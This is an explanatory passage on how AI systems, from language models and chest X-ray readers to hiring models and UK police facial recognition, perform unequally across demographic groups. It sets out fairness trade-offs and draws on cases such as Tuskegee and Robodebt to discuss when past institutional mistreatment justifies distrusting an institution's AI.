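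People who write English less fluently also get slightly worse answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a language model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into English of varying quality, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models. The researchers rated aspects of each request's English, such as vocabulary and organisation, on a four-point scale. A one-point improvement raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they tended to answer badly organised requests with badly organised text. Another language model judged the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

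How accurately a model answers, and whether it answers at all, may also depend on what users say about themselves. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all became less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a non-native speaker with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography. These models are now more than two years old, and a language model wrote most of the biographies, which may caricature the people they describe. The experiment shows that such an effect can occur, but it is poor evidence of its size today.

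### Medical imaging

A diagnostic model can match doctors' average accuracy and still have error rates that vary more between groups of patients than theirs do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays. On 666 X-rays that three radiologists also read, it detected three conditions about as well as they did or better, but its miss rate varied more between groups. It was more likely to label sick patients as healthy if they were women, aged 18 to 40, or Black, and especially if they were Black women. In a large Spanish collection of X-rays, its miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and by 24 points for one of them.

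Results for breast screening are more reassuring. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no notable differences between an AI system and the first human reader by age, ethnicity, breast density or the deprivation of the area where women lived. The results were inconclusive for women in one deprivation band and women of mixed ethnicity, because these groups had few cancers. Comparing the AI with a human reading the same group's scans can show whether replacing that reader would leave women in the group worse off, but not whether the AI is equally accurate for every group. If the human reader misses more cancers in one group than in others, an AI that matches the reader's accuracy in each group will too.

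Many other reassuring results come from studies too small to detect a gap. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference by race or breast density, but had only 202 patients. The alarming evidence can also look stronger than it is. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and reported that several had found lower sensitivity, meaning more missed disease, in Black and Hispanic patients. But many of the 27, including one about waiting times in emergency departments, did not compare an AI system's accuracy between groups.

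### When there is no correct answer

Researchers can measure transcription errors by comparing a transcript with what the speaker said. They have no correct answers to check against for who deserves a job interview, so they change one detail, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the output changes. This measures differences in treatment rather than in accuracy.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, put white-named applicants through to a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to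 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from 2026, showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

The old bias in favour of white names therefore no longer appears in this test, but the test is narrow because the models were given only the job's title, company, location and date. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of the advert, and six models gave women lower scores when the advert stressed assertiveness and gave non-white candidates lower scores when it contained coded exclusionary language. The effects came mainly from explicit labels of the candidate's sex or race, which real applications often lack. Gao and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, not commercial screening products. They note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells such a product,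 must face claims that it discriminates against Black, female and older applicants.

Equal treatment also does not make a screening tool good at judging applicants, since a tool that rejected people at random would treat groups equally too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that when one model compared an underqualified applicant's résumé with a copy that had no name, it marked down the named version whether the name was Black, Hispanic or white.

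Tests of clinical advice work in the same way. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient's social group. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups with the same symptoms, and recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* tested ten models and found a smaller effect, with the odds of a recommended mental health assessment about 50% higher for low-income patients than for the control group. If a patient's social group is medically irrelevant, two different recommendations for the same symptoms cannot both be best, but these experiments do not show whether the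 models are overtreating one group or neglecting the other.

Dialect can change how a model describes a person even when nobody mentions race. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models matching sentences in African American and standard American English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the speaker. According to the summary in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), most of the models had associations with the dialect that were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The models were more favourable when the researchers named the speaker's race. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback removed the prejudice.

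Later tests have also found dialect bias in language models. Abdullah and Orji gave ten models sentences from possible tenants, neighbours and flatmates, and all ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to worse adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English drew better adjectives than standard American English for tenants but worse ones for flatmates, which suggests that the models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to the speaker's origin. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias grew when models rated two texts together, as they might when ranking applicants. Naming the dialect also increased the bias, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. Extra training reduced the bias on some traits, but less consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

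These studies measure associations and ratings, and a model that links a dialect with laziness might not reject the speaker's application. But they help explain why audits based on names can find no bias against Black applicants even when the way they write counts against them.

### Why the gaps arise

Models learn less about speech and writing that are rare in their training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. More data can help a great deal. According to *TRIDENT*, the large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, compared with 30% for a smaller version that researchers had trained further on Patois recordings. The researchers' formula implies that doubling the data cuts errors by about 17%, and doubling the size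 of the model cuts them by about 16%.

Engineers often blame the accuracy gap on how language models split text into chunks called tokens. A dialect spelling such as "buildin'" may take three tokens where "building" takes one. Yang tested this explanation by making nine models process every text one character at a time. The gap narrowed in four and widened in five, so the problem lies at least partly in what the models learned in training.

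Developers may not notice such gaps because they rarely test for them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports for the speech systems they studied, and only 12 took any account of different accents.

**Sometimes the input lacks the information an AI system needs.** Dense breast tissue and tumours look alike on an X-ray. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* reports that mammography detects 85.7% of cancers in women with the least dense breasts and 61.0% in those with the densest. AI systems have the same difficulty. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* found that dense breasts accounted for a larger share of their false alarms than of their correct detections. More training data cannot fully solve this, though a different type of scan might. A patient's words can also be harder for AI to interpret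 than a doctor's notes. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own way.

An AI system can make accurate predictions and still disadvantage a group if it predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software ranked the Black patients as less needy. An auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs could have found them equally accurate for both groups, and would have seen the gap only by comparing the predictions with patients' health.

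**A threshold that suits the majority can miss sick patients in a smaller group.** Many systems raise an alarm when a score passes a cut-off. Suppose that sick patients in a large group score between 60 and 80 and healthy ones below 40, while sick patients in a small group score between 40 and 60 and healthy ones below 20. A cut-off of 50 catches every sick patient in the large group but misses about half of them in the small one. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a standard measure of ranking, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Here it would be 100% within each group, so it would not reveal the missed patients.

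*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) re-analysed published models and concluded that their gaps arise at this shared cut-off. Yang and colleagues' chest X-ray results fit that explanation. CheXzero missed illnesses more often in some groups, and those groups also had fewer false alarms, as happens when a cut-off is too high for a group. A hospital can correct this kind of gap by moving the cut-off, without retraining the model.

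### Reliability for a group is several numbers

Suppose a bank uses software to predict which loan applicants will default. It rates each applicant as high risk, meaning an 80% chance of default, or low risk, meaning a 10% chance. The bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two districts, Northside and Southside, and people in Southside default more often.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
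| Applicants who would default | 240 | 450 |
| Scored high risk | 200 (160 would default) | 500 (400 would default) |
| Scored low risk | 800 (80 would default) | 500 (50 would default) |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 85% |
| False positives, among those who would repay | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 100 of 550 (18.2%) |
| False negatives, among those who would default | 80 of 240 (33.3%) | 50 of 450 (11.1%) |

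The scores mean the same thing in both districts, since 80% of applicants scored as high risk and 10% of those scored as low risk would default in each. Overall accuracy is also similar. But an applicant who would repay is more than three times as likely to be wrongly scored as high risk in Southside as in the other district.

The bank cannot remove this difference by adjusting the scores without giving up something else. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: scores match the real risk within each group, the average score of people who would repay is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who would default. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or both groups have the same base rate, which here is the share of people who would default.

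The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of those who would repay, and y the average score of those who would default. If the scores match the real risk, the average score of the whole group equals b:

(1 − b)x + by = b, and therefore x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same, so b must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. At the bank, the average score of people who would repay is 13.7% in Northside and 22.7% in Southside.

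Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. If v is the share of people labelled high risk who would default, then:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

When b differs between groups, v and both error rates cannot all be equal across the groups unless the predictor is perfect. The bank could lower Southside's false positive rate to 5.3% by randomly ignoring seven in ten of its high-risk scores there. It would then miss 74% of the people there who would default, instead of 11%.

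This result does not justify every gap. Speech recognition has no base rate of this kind, because everyone's words are there to be transcribed, so it is mathematically possible for a system to serve all accents equally well. Better predictions would also shrink the bank's gaps. The bank may even be partly responsible for the base rate, if charging people in Southside higher interest causes more of them to default.

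The loan officer and the applicant need different numbers, as do the detective and the person whose face comes up as a match. The officer needs to know how likely an applicant with a given score is to repay, and by that measure the software is equally reliable in both districts. An applicant who knows that she would repay is concerned with the false positive rate, which makes the software much less reliable for her in Southside. A patient who has just had a clear scan is more like the loan officer, because she does not know whether she is ill. She needs to know what share of people in her group with a clear scan turn out to have the disease, and a low miss rate does not guarantee that this share is small if the disease is common in her group.

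## What did police facial recognition reveal about average accuracy?

British police use facial recognition software to search for suspects. In laboratory tests, when the person was in the database, the software found them in about 99% of searches, and it did so about equally well for white, Asian and Black people. When the person was not in the database, however, it was far more likely to suggest somebody else for Asian and Black people than for white people. The 99% figure does not include these false matches, which were the main difference between the groups.

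### How a search works

Police use the software after a crime, when they have a picture of someone they cannot name, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell. The software compares the picture with about 19 million custody images (photographs police take of people they detain) in the Police National Database and lists the closest matches. A trained operator then examines the list, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and should look for other evidence before acting.

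Police can also set a threshold, which is the lowest score an image needs to appear on the list. A lower threshold makes the software less likely to leave out the right person but more likely to include wrong people.

Testers report two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return at least one person when the person in the picture is not in the database, so every suggestion is wrong. If the false positive rate is 4%, 40 in every 1,000 such searches produce a false alarm. The chance that a particular match is wrong is a different figure, because it also depends on how often the database contains the person police are looking for.

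A false alarm harms someone whose custody image is in the database, not the person in the search photo. But because the software looks for similar faces, most people it wrongly suggests share that person's ethnic group and sex.

### What the laboratory found

The Home Office commissioned Britain's national measurement institute to test the software, which a company called Cognitec makes. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), published that December, describes tests with pictures of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 images, and 3,914 for people who were not. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

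| Threshold | Right person found | False alarms, white | False alarms, Asian | False alarms, Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

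At a threshold of 0.8, 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce 0.4 false alarms if they were white, 40 if they were Asian and 55 if they were Black. The figure for Black people is an average of two very different rates, 99 false alarms per 1,000 searches for Black women and 4 for Black men.

The exact ratios are uncertain. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) that, at certain settings, searches for Asian people produced false positives 100 times as often as searches for white people did. But the laboratory tested only 168 white people, with about ten searches each, so their false positive rate of 0.04% amounts to roughly one false alarm. One more would have halved the ratio, though the gap is still far too large to be chance.

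The software raised no false alarms for any group at 0.9, the highest threshold in the table, but it missed 13% of the Black people in the database, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people. A missed match does little harm to the person in the picture, though it may leave a victim's case unsolved. The best compromise for these pictures was around 0.85, where the software found the right person 97.4% of the time and raised very few false alarms for any group.

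The problem extends beyond Cognitec. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites research on the best-performing system of March 2025, whose false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This ratio compares two extreme groups, and the higher rate could still be low if the lower one is tiny. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and the company said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

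### An average that depends on who police search for

Across the laboratory's whole sample, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 2.7%. But Asian and Black people made up a much larger share of this sample than of the people British police arrest. If police searched for each group in proportion to its share of the arrests that the laboratory lists, the overall rate would be about 0.55%, or five or six false alarms per 1,000 searches, even though the software would be no more accurate for anyone. Fewer than a fifth of the searches would be for Asian or Black people, but these would produce more than nine in ten of the false alarms.

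The average can also mislead a detective about how much to trust a match. Suppose half of the people police search for are in the database. At 0.8, 1,000 searches for Black women would find the right person 497 times and produce about 50 false alarms, so roughly one match in eleven would be wrong. The same number of searches for white people would find the right person about 494 times and probably produce no false alarms. If only one in ten were in the database, nearly half of the matches for Black women would be wrong. A detective who had learned to trust the software from searches for mostly white people would trust it too much when searching for a Black woman.

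These calculations use laboratory rates, and real searches are harder. The national database has about a hundred times as many images as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. Security camera pictures are also often worse than the laboratory's, so the software probably finds the right person less often in police searches than it did in the test.

### Raising the threshold, then reversing the change

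Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates Britain's police forces. Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

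The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how much useful information the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If most of the possible matches that disappeared in real use were the wrong people, the forces lost little and innocent people were safer. But poor pictures can also give correct matches low scores, and if that happened, the forces lost real suspects. The number of leads alone cannot justify the reversal, because the council would also have needed to count how many of the lost matches were correct.

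The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. Indirect evidence suggests it is low. The Home Office said the software found the right person in over 99% of tests at the police's operational setting, and in the laboratory this happened only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. CaraComp reports that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% before the council raised the threshold, although changes in the pictures or the database could also explain the increase.

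The Home Office acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results, but said this happened "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances include any search, at a low enough threshold, for someone who is not in the database, and such searches may be common.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies about their use of data. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before and was disappointed not to have been told earlier. Officials who oversee local police forces complained in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) that nobody had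 told the affected communities about failures that had been known for some time. This may be a case of institutional betrayal, in which an institution harms people who depend on it or fails to protect them. Because they had not been told, Asian and Black people also could not use the laboratory's figures to decide how far to trust the system.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Wilding (2026) reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that Choudhury had been working at the time of the burglary and had never been to Milton Keynes. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers questioned him. When they showed him a picture of the suspect, he asked whether it looked anything like him, and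 they laughed at how little it did.

After he complained, Choudhury learned that facial recognition had suggested him as a match. His photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture, which exposed him to a second mistaken arrest.

Thames Valley Police wrote to Choudhury that bias in the technology may have caused his arrest. The force denied that the arrest was racial profiling, saying that officers had assessed the images themselves. But their assessment should have prevented the arrest if Choudhury and the suspect looked as different as he and the officers who questioned him thought. This case alone cannot prove that bias caused the match, since the software also makes mistakes with white faces. It does show that officers can approve a match even when the resemblance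 is poor.

Wilding also describes a Black man whom South Wales Police wrongly arrested over stalking offences. He was 32nd on a list of suggested matches. The force paid him damages in November 2025 and apologised.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by that month, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This is weak evidence that there had been none, because people may never learn that the software led police to them. Parliament's human rights committee was still asking the Home Office in March 2026 how it kept track of such arrests. Preston, Lowe and their co-signatories said that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

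### Does human review protect the public?

The Home Office argues that trained people protect the public from the software's mistakes. The software makes no decisions, and police must treat its results as leads to investigate rather than as evidence. An operator and an investigator both examine any match, and they should look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place before the laboratory's test, and that police have since reissued the training and guidance.

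This is a serious argument, because a false alarm that an operator rejects does no harm to the person in the database. But the laboratory did not test how well operators reject wrong matches, so we can't tell from its report how much protection they provide. To remove the bias, operators would also have to reject a larger share of false alarms for the groups that have more of them. If they rejected nine in ten for every group, 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.8 would still leave 0.04 false alarms for white people, 4 for Asian people and 5.5 for Black people. Every group would face fewer false alarms, but the ratios between the groups would be the same.

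Operators also have a difficult task. The software gives them the most similar faces it can find among 19 million images, so the wrong people on the list may look more like the suspect than a stranger police found by other means would.

At the Home Office's request, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services examined how police use retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Its November 2026 report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

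The inspectors also found that some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Police had kept custody images they should have deleted, and CaraComp adds that they did not always record their searches. Without records, neither a wrongly suspected person nor an auditor can easily find out why police chose that person.

The inspectors found excessive reliance in only a small number of cases, and operators may correctly reject thousands of wrong matches each year, so these findings do not show that human review usually fails. But they do contradict the Home Office's assurance that users always look for corroborating evidence. The safeguard depends on investigators knowing that a match is only a lead, and some of them did not know this.

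### Will the replacement solve the problem?

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong match scored above 3,051. (Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's.) With any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the algorithm therefore found the right person in all 3,513 searches and produced no false alarms for any group.

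This is a large improvement, and it shows that police can find suspects without accepting the old software's bias. But the laboratory used the same good-quality pictures and a database of similar size. The gap between correct and wrong matches could close when police search 19 million images with blurred pictures. The test also included only 60 Black women. Roughly 590 searches for them produced no false alarms, but the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

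The threshold will still matter. When the laboratory lowered it until 5% of searches for people not in the database produced false alarms, the false alarm rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for white men. The differences between ethnic groups were small enough to be due to chance, however. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence, but that police can consider changing them nationally as a matter of operational policy. Forces could again ask for a lower threshold to get more leads.

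The new algorithm is not yet in general use. The Home Office had expected it to become operational in 2026, but in November of that year it said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could roll it out from 2027. It also promised a watchdog that could seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

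American police have made similar mistakes. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software matched a picture from a shop's security camera with his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours for a theft he had not committed. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest people solely because of a facial recognition match. Other forces continued to make the same error. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, criticises Jacksonville officers for treating possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of investigating further.

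The failure is the same as in Choudhury's case, but Choudhury was in the database because police had detained him before, while Williams could be matched because he had a driving licence. Searching licence photographs exposes far more people to false matches, though it spreads the risk beyond people police have already arrested. Wilding reported in April 2026 that a bill then before Parliament would make such searches possible in Britain.

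There is no complete count of wrongful arrests or of the searches that led to them, so the known cases cannot show how often such arrests happen. Some critics consider facial recognition too dangerous even if it is fully accurate. They include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group for which Guariglia (2025) wrote *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

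### Who has reason to trust the system?

If the laboratory's rates at 0.8 held in practice, a police official responsible for thousands of searches could reasonably trust the Cognitec software to produce useful leads. It would nearly always find a suspect who was in the database, and she could use the average number of false alarms to estimate how many staff she needed to check them. She would not have good reason to trust a match as proof of identity, or to assume her officers were checking matches properly.

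A white man whose custody image is in the database has good reason to think the software will rarely mistake him for another white suspect at that threshold. He should be less confident if police use a lower threshold, because at 0.7, 8.4% of searches for white men who were not in the test database produced a false alarm. The inspectors' findings also give him reason to worry about what would happen if the software picked him out.

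A Black woman whose image is in the database has reason to trust the software less than the official does, because searches for women like her produce many more false alarms. Her own chance of a false match may be small, since police arrest relatively few Black women and any false alarm could pick out one of many other people instead. A Black man would have reason to expect fewer false alarms than she does, and an Asian man about half as many. She could spend the night in a cell if the software wrongly picks her out, while the official would lose some of an officer's time.

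## When is past mistreatment by an institution a reason to distrust its AI?

Past mistreatment is a good reason to distrust an institution's new AI system if the cause of the mistreatment remains. It is a weaker reason if somebody else runs the system, for a different purpose, and people can get its errors corrected. People often have to judge this without knowing the system's error rates. Until the laboratory's findings on facial recognition became public, for example, Asian and Black people in Britain could judge the technology only by how police had treated them.

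### Institutional betrayal

*Institutional Betrayal*, by Smith and Freyd, distinguishes two ways an institution can betray people who trust or depend on it. The institution can harm them, for example by punishing a student who reports a sexual assault, or fail to protect them, for example by ignoring her report. Freyd's examples in the University of Oregon's *Professor describes how institutions betray sex assault victims* include discriminatory rules and a failure to help disaster victims. Failures to protect can be harder to recognise because it is less clear what the institution should have done.

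An institution can betray people in this sense even if they never trusted it. Smith and Freyd give the example of a member of a marginalised group who doubts that the legal system will take domestic violence seriously but must use it to get a divorce. Welfare claimants also often depend on an institution they don't trust.

Smith and Freyd's questionnaire asks what the institution did, such as covering up an assault or making it hard to report, rather than how betrayed people felt. This matters for judging AI systems because an institution's conduct is evidence of its trustworthiness, while a feeling of betrayal may not be. But most of their evidence concerns sexual violence, and some is indirect. In one study they cite, women assaulted during military service had more health problems than women assaulted as civilians, even after researchers allowed for the number of assaults. Smith and Freyd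 attribute the difference to the women's dependence on the military, but the study did not measure betrayal.

### The syphilis study at Tuskegee

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed 399 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease developed without treatment. Staff told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". Penicillin became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, but the researchers withheld it and discouraged the men from consulting other doctors. The study ended after a journalist exposed it. By then, according to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005), 28 of the men had died directly of syphilis and 100 had related complications. Forty of their wives had caught the disease, and 19 of their children had been born with it.

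Popular accounts of the Tuskegee study get some details wrong. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, points out that some of the men did receive penicillin, and that Black-run institutions coordinated the local work. A man interviewed for *Medical Mistrust on Prostate Cancer Screening* believed that the researchers had injected the men with syphilis, but the men already had it. He was wrong about how the men got syphilis, but what the researchers did was still a good reason to distrust them.

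Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tried to measure how the news affected older Black men's health. The whole country heard about the study at once, so they could not compare people who had heard with people who had not. They reasoned that the news would most affect people who resembled the men in the study and lived near them. They therefore compared the change in Black men's use of health care after 1972 with the change among white men and Black women, and checked whether the difference was larger closer to Tuskegee.

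After news of the Tuskegee syphilis study broke, Black men's use of outpatient care fell more the closer they lived to Tuskegee. For each standard deviation closer (a measure of how widely distances vary), they had 1.29 fewer outpatient contacts with doctors a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a fall of 20–30% from their earlier average. They also went into hospital less often but stayed longer, as you would expect if they were sicker when they arrived. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the news reduced Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

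Other researchers dispute this estimate. The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016) called it odd that the news would drive Black men away from doctors but not Black women, who presumably heard the same news and shared the same fears. The article also noted that the area around Tuskegee includes most of the Deep South, where Black men's health care could have been worse for many reasons, such as doctors turning them away.

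Alsan and Wanamaker anticipated some of these objections. The pattern held when they looked only at the South, and it was stronger around Tuskegee than around at least 92% of the other places they tried as the centre. They found the same geographical pattern in people's mistrust of doctors, but those data came from a 1998 survey, so they could not show that mistrust rose in 1972. Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, re-examined the data and concluded that there was no credible evidence that the study's disclosure had increased deaths among Black men. Econ Journal Watch (2024) published his critique and invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply.

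The 1.4-year estimate is therefore contested. The dispute is about how people reacted to the news and how this affected their health, not whether they had reason to distrust the Public Health Service, which they did even if nobody missed an appointment because of it.

### Mistreatment that continues

Black Americans also have more recent reasons to distrust doctors. Susan Reverby, a historian of the Tuskegee study, told The New York Times that people often use "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism. The historian Alice Dreger told the newspaper that African Americans who distrust the health care system "don't have to look back 40 years" for reasons.

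Surveys have linked mistreatment in health care to distrust. In *Correlates of Patient Trust in Doctors*, Black respondents trusted doctors less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for experiences of discrimination in medical care. In *Racial Discrimination as a Traumatic Bedrock of Healthcare Avoidance*, people who reported more betrayal by health care institutions also reported more mistrust (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match) and were more likely to expect to avoid care (0.48). These correlations cannot show which came first, since people who already distrust doctors may be quicker to interpret rudeness as discrimination. Other surveys have linked discrimination to lower trust in medical AI.

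Patients' complaints are often about being ignored. In *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness*, Cueva, Marshall and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 patients in a Seattle hospital. On a five-point scale, the patients gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that health workers do not take the complaints of people like them seriously, and 3.0 to the statement that health workers treat them like "guinea pigs". Cueva and colleagues describe the patients' overall mistrust as high, but the average score was 36.6 on a scale from 12 to 60, close to the midpoint.

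The reasons for distrust also vary among Black Americans. In the prostate cancer study, most African American men cited the history of unfair treatment in the United States, while most African immigrants associated Western medicine with colonialism. Many people do not share the distrust. *Racial and ethnic differences in social determinants of health* found high mistrust in 14.2% of Black patients with liver cancer, far more than the 0.7% of white patients but still a minority.

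### Robodebt

The Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019. Its software was simple automation that did not learn from data or make predictions. It compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, and did some division.

Benefits depended on how much a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures generally covered a whole year. When the two sets of figures did not match, Centrelink asked the person to explain, sometimes years later. If she did not reply or could not find her old payslips, the software spread her annual income evenly over the year.

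Suppose a woman earned 30,000 Australian dollars in three months, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit for the other nine. She earned about $4,615 a fortnight while working and nothing afterwards, but the software divided $30,000 by 26 and recorded an income of $1,154 for every fortnight of the year. In 2016, a single person without children lost the whole benefit once they earned a little over $1,000 a fortnight. By this calculation, she had never been entitled to any benefit and owed the government roughly $10,000, even though she had reported her income correctly.

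Averaging income gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It goes wrong for casual and seasonal workers, who are also likely to move on and off benefits, so the scheme was least reliable for many of the people it was most likely to check.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

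In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised officials that calculating debts in this way might be unlawful. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Centrelink did not appeal his decisions, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with false debts could not easily learn that someone had already won with the same argument. The government stopped using averaging only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

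The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Robodebt involved both forms of institutional betrayal, because the government demanded money that people did not owe and then failed to protect them when it learned that the method was probably unlawful.

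### Systems built to suspect people

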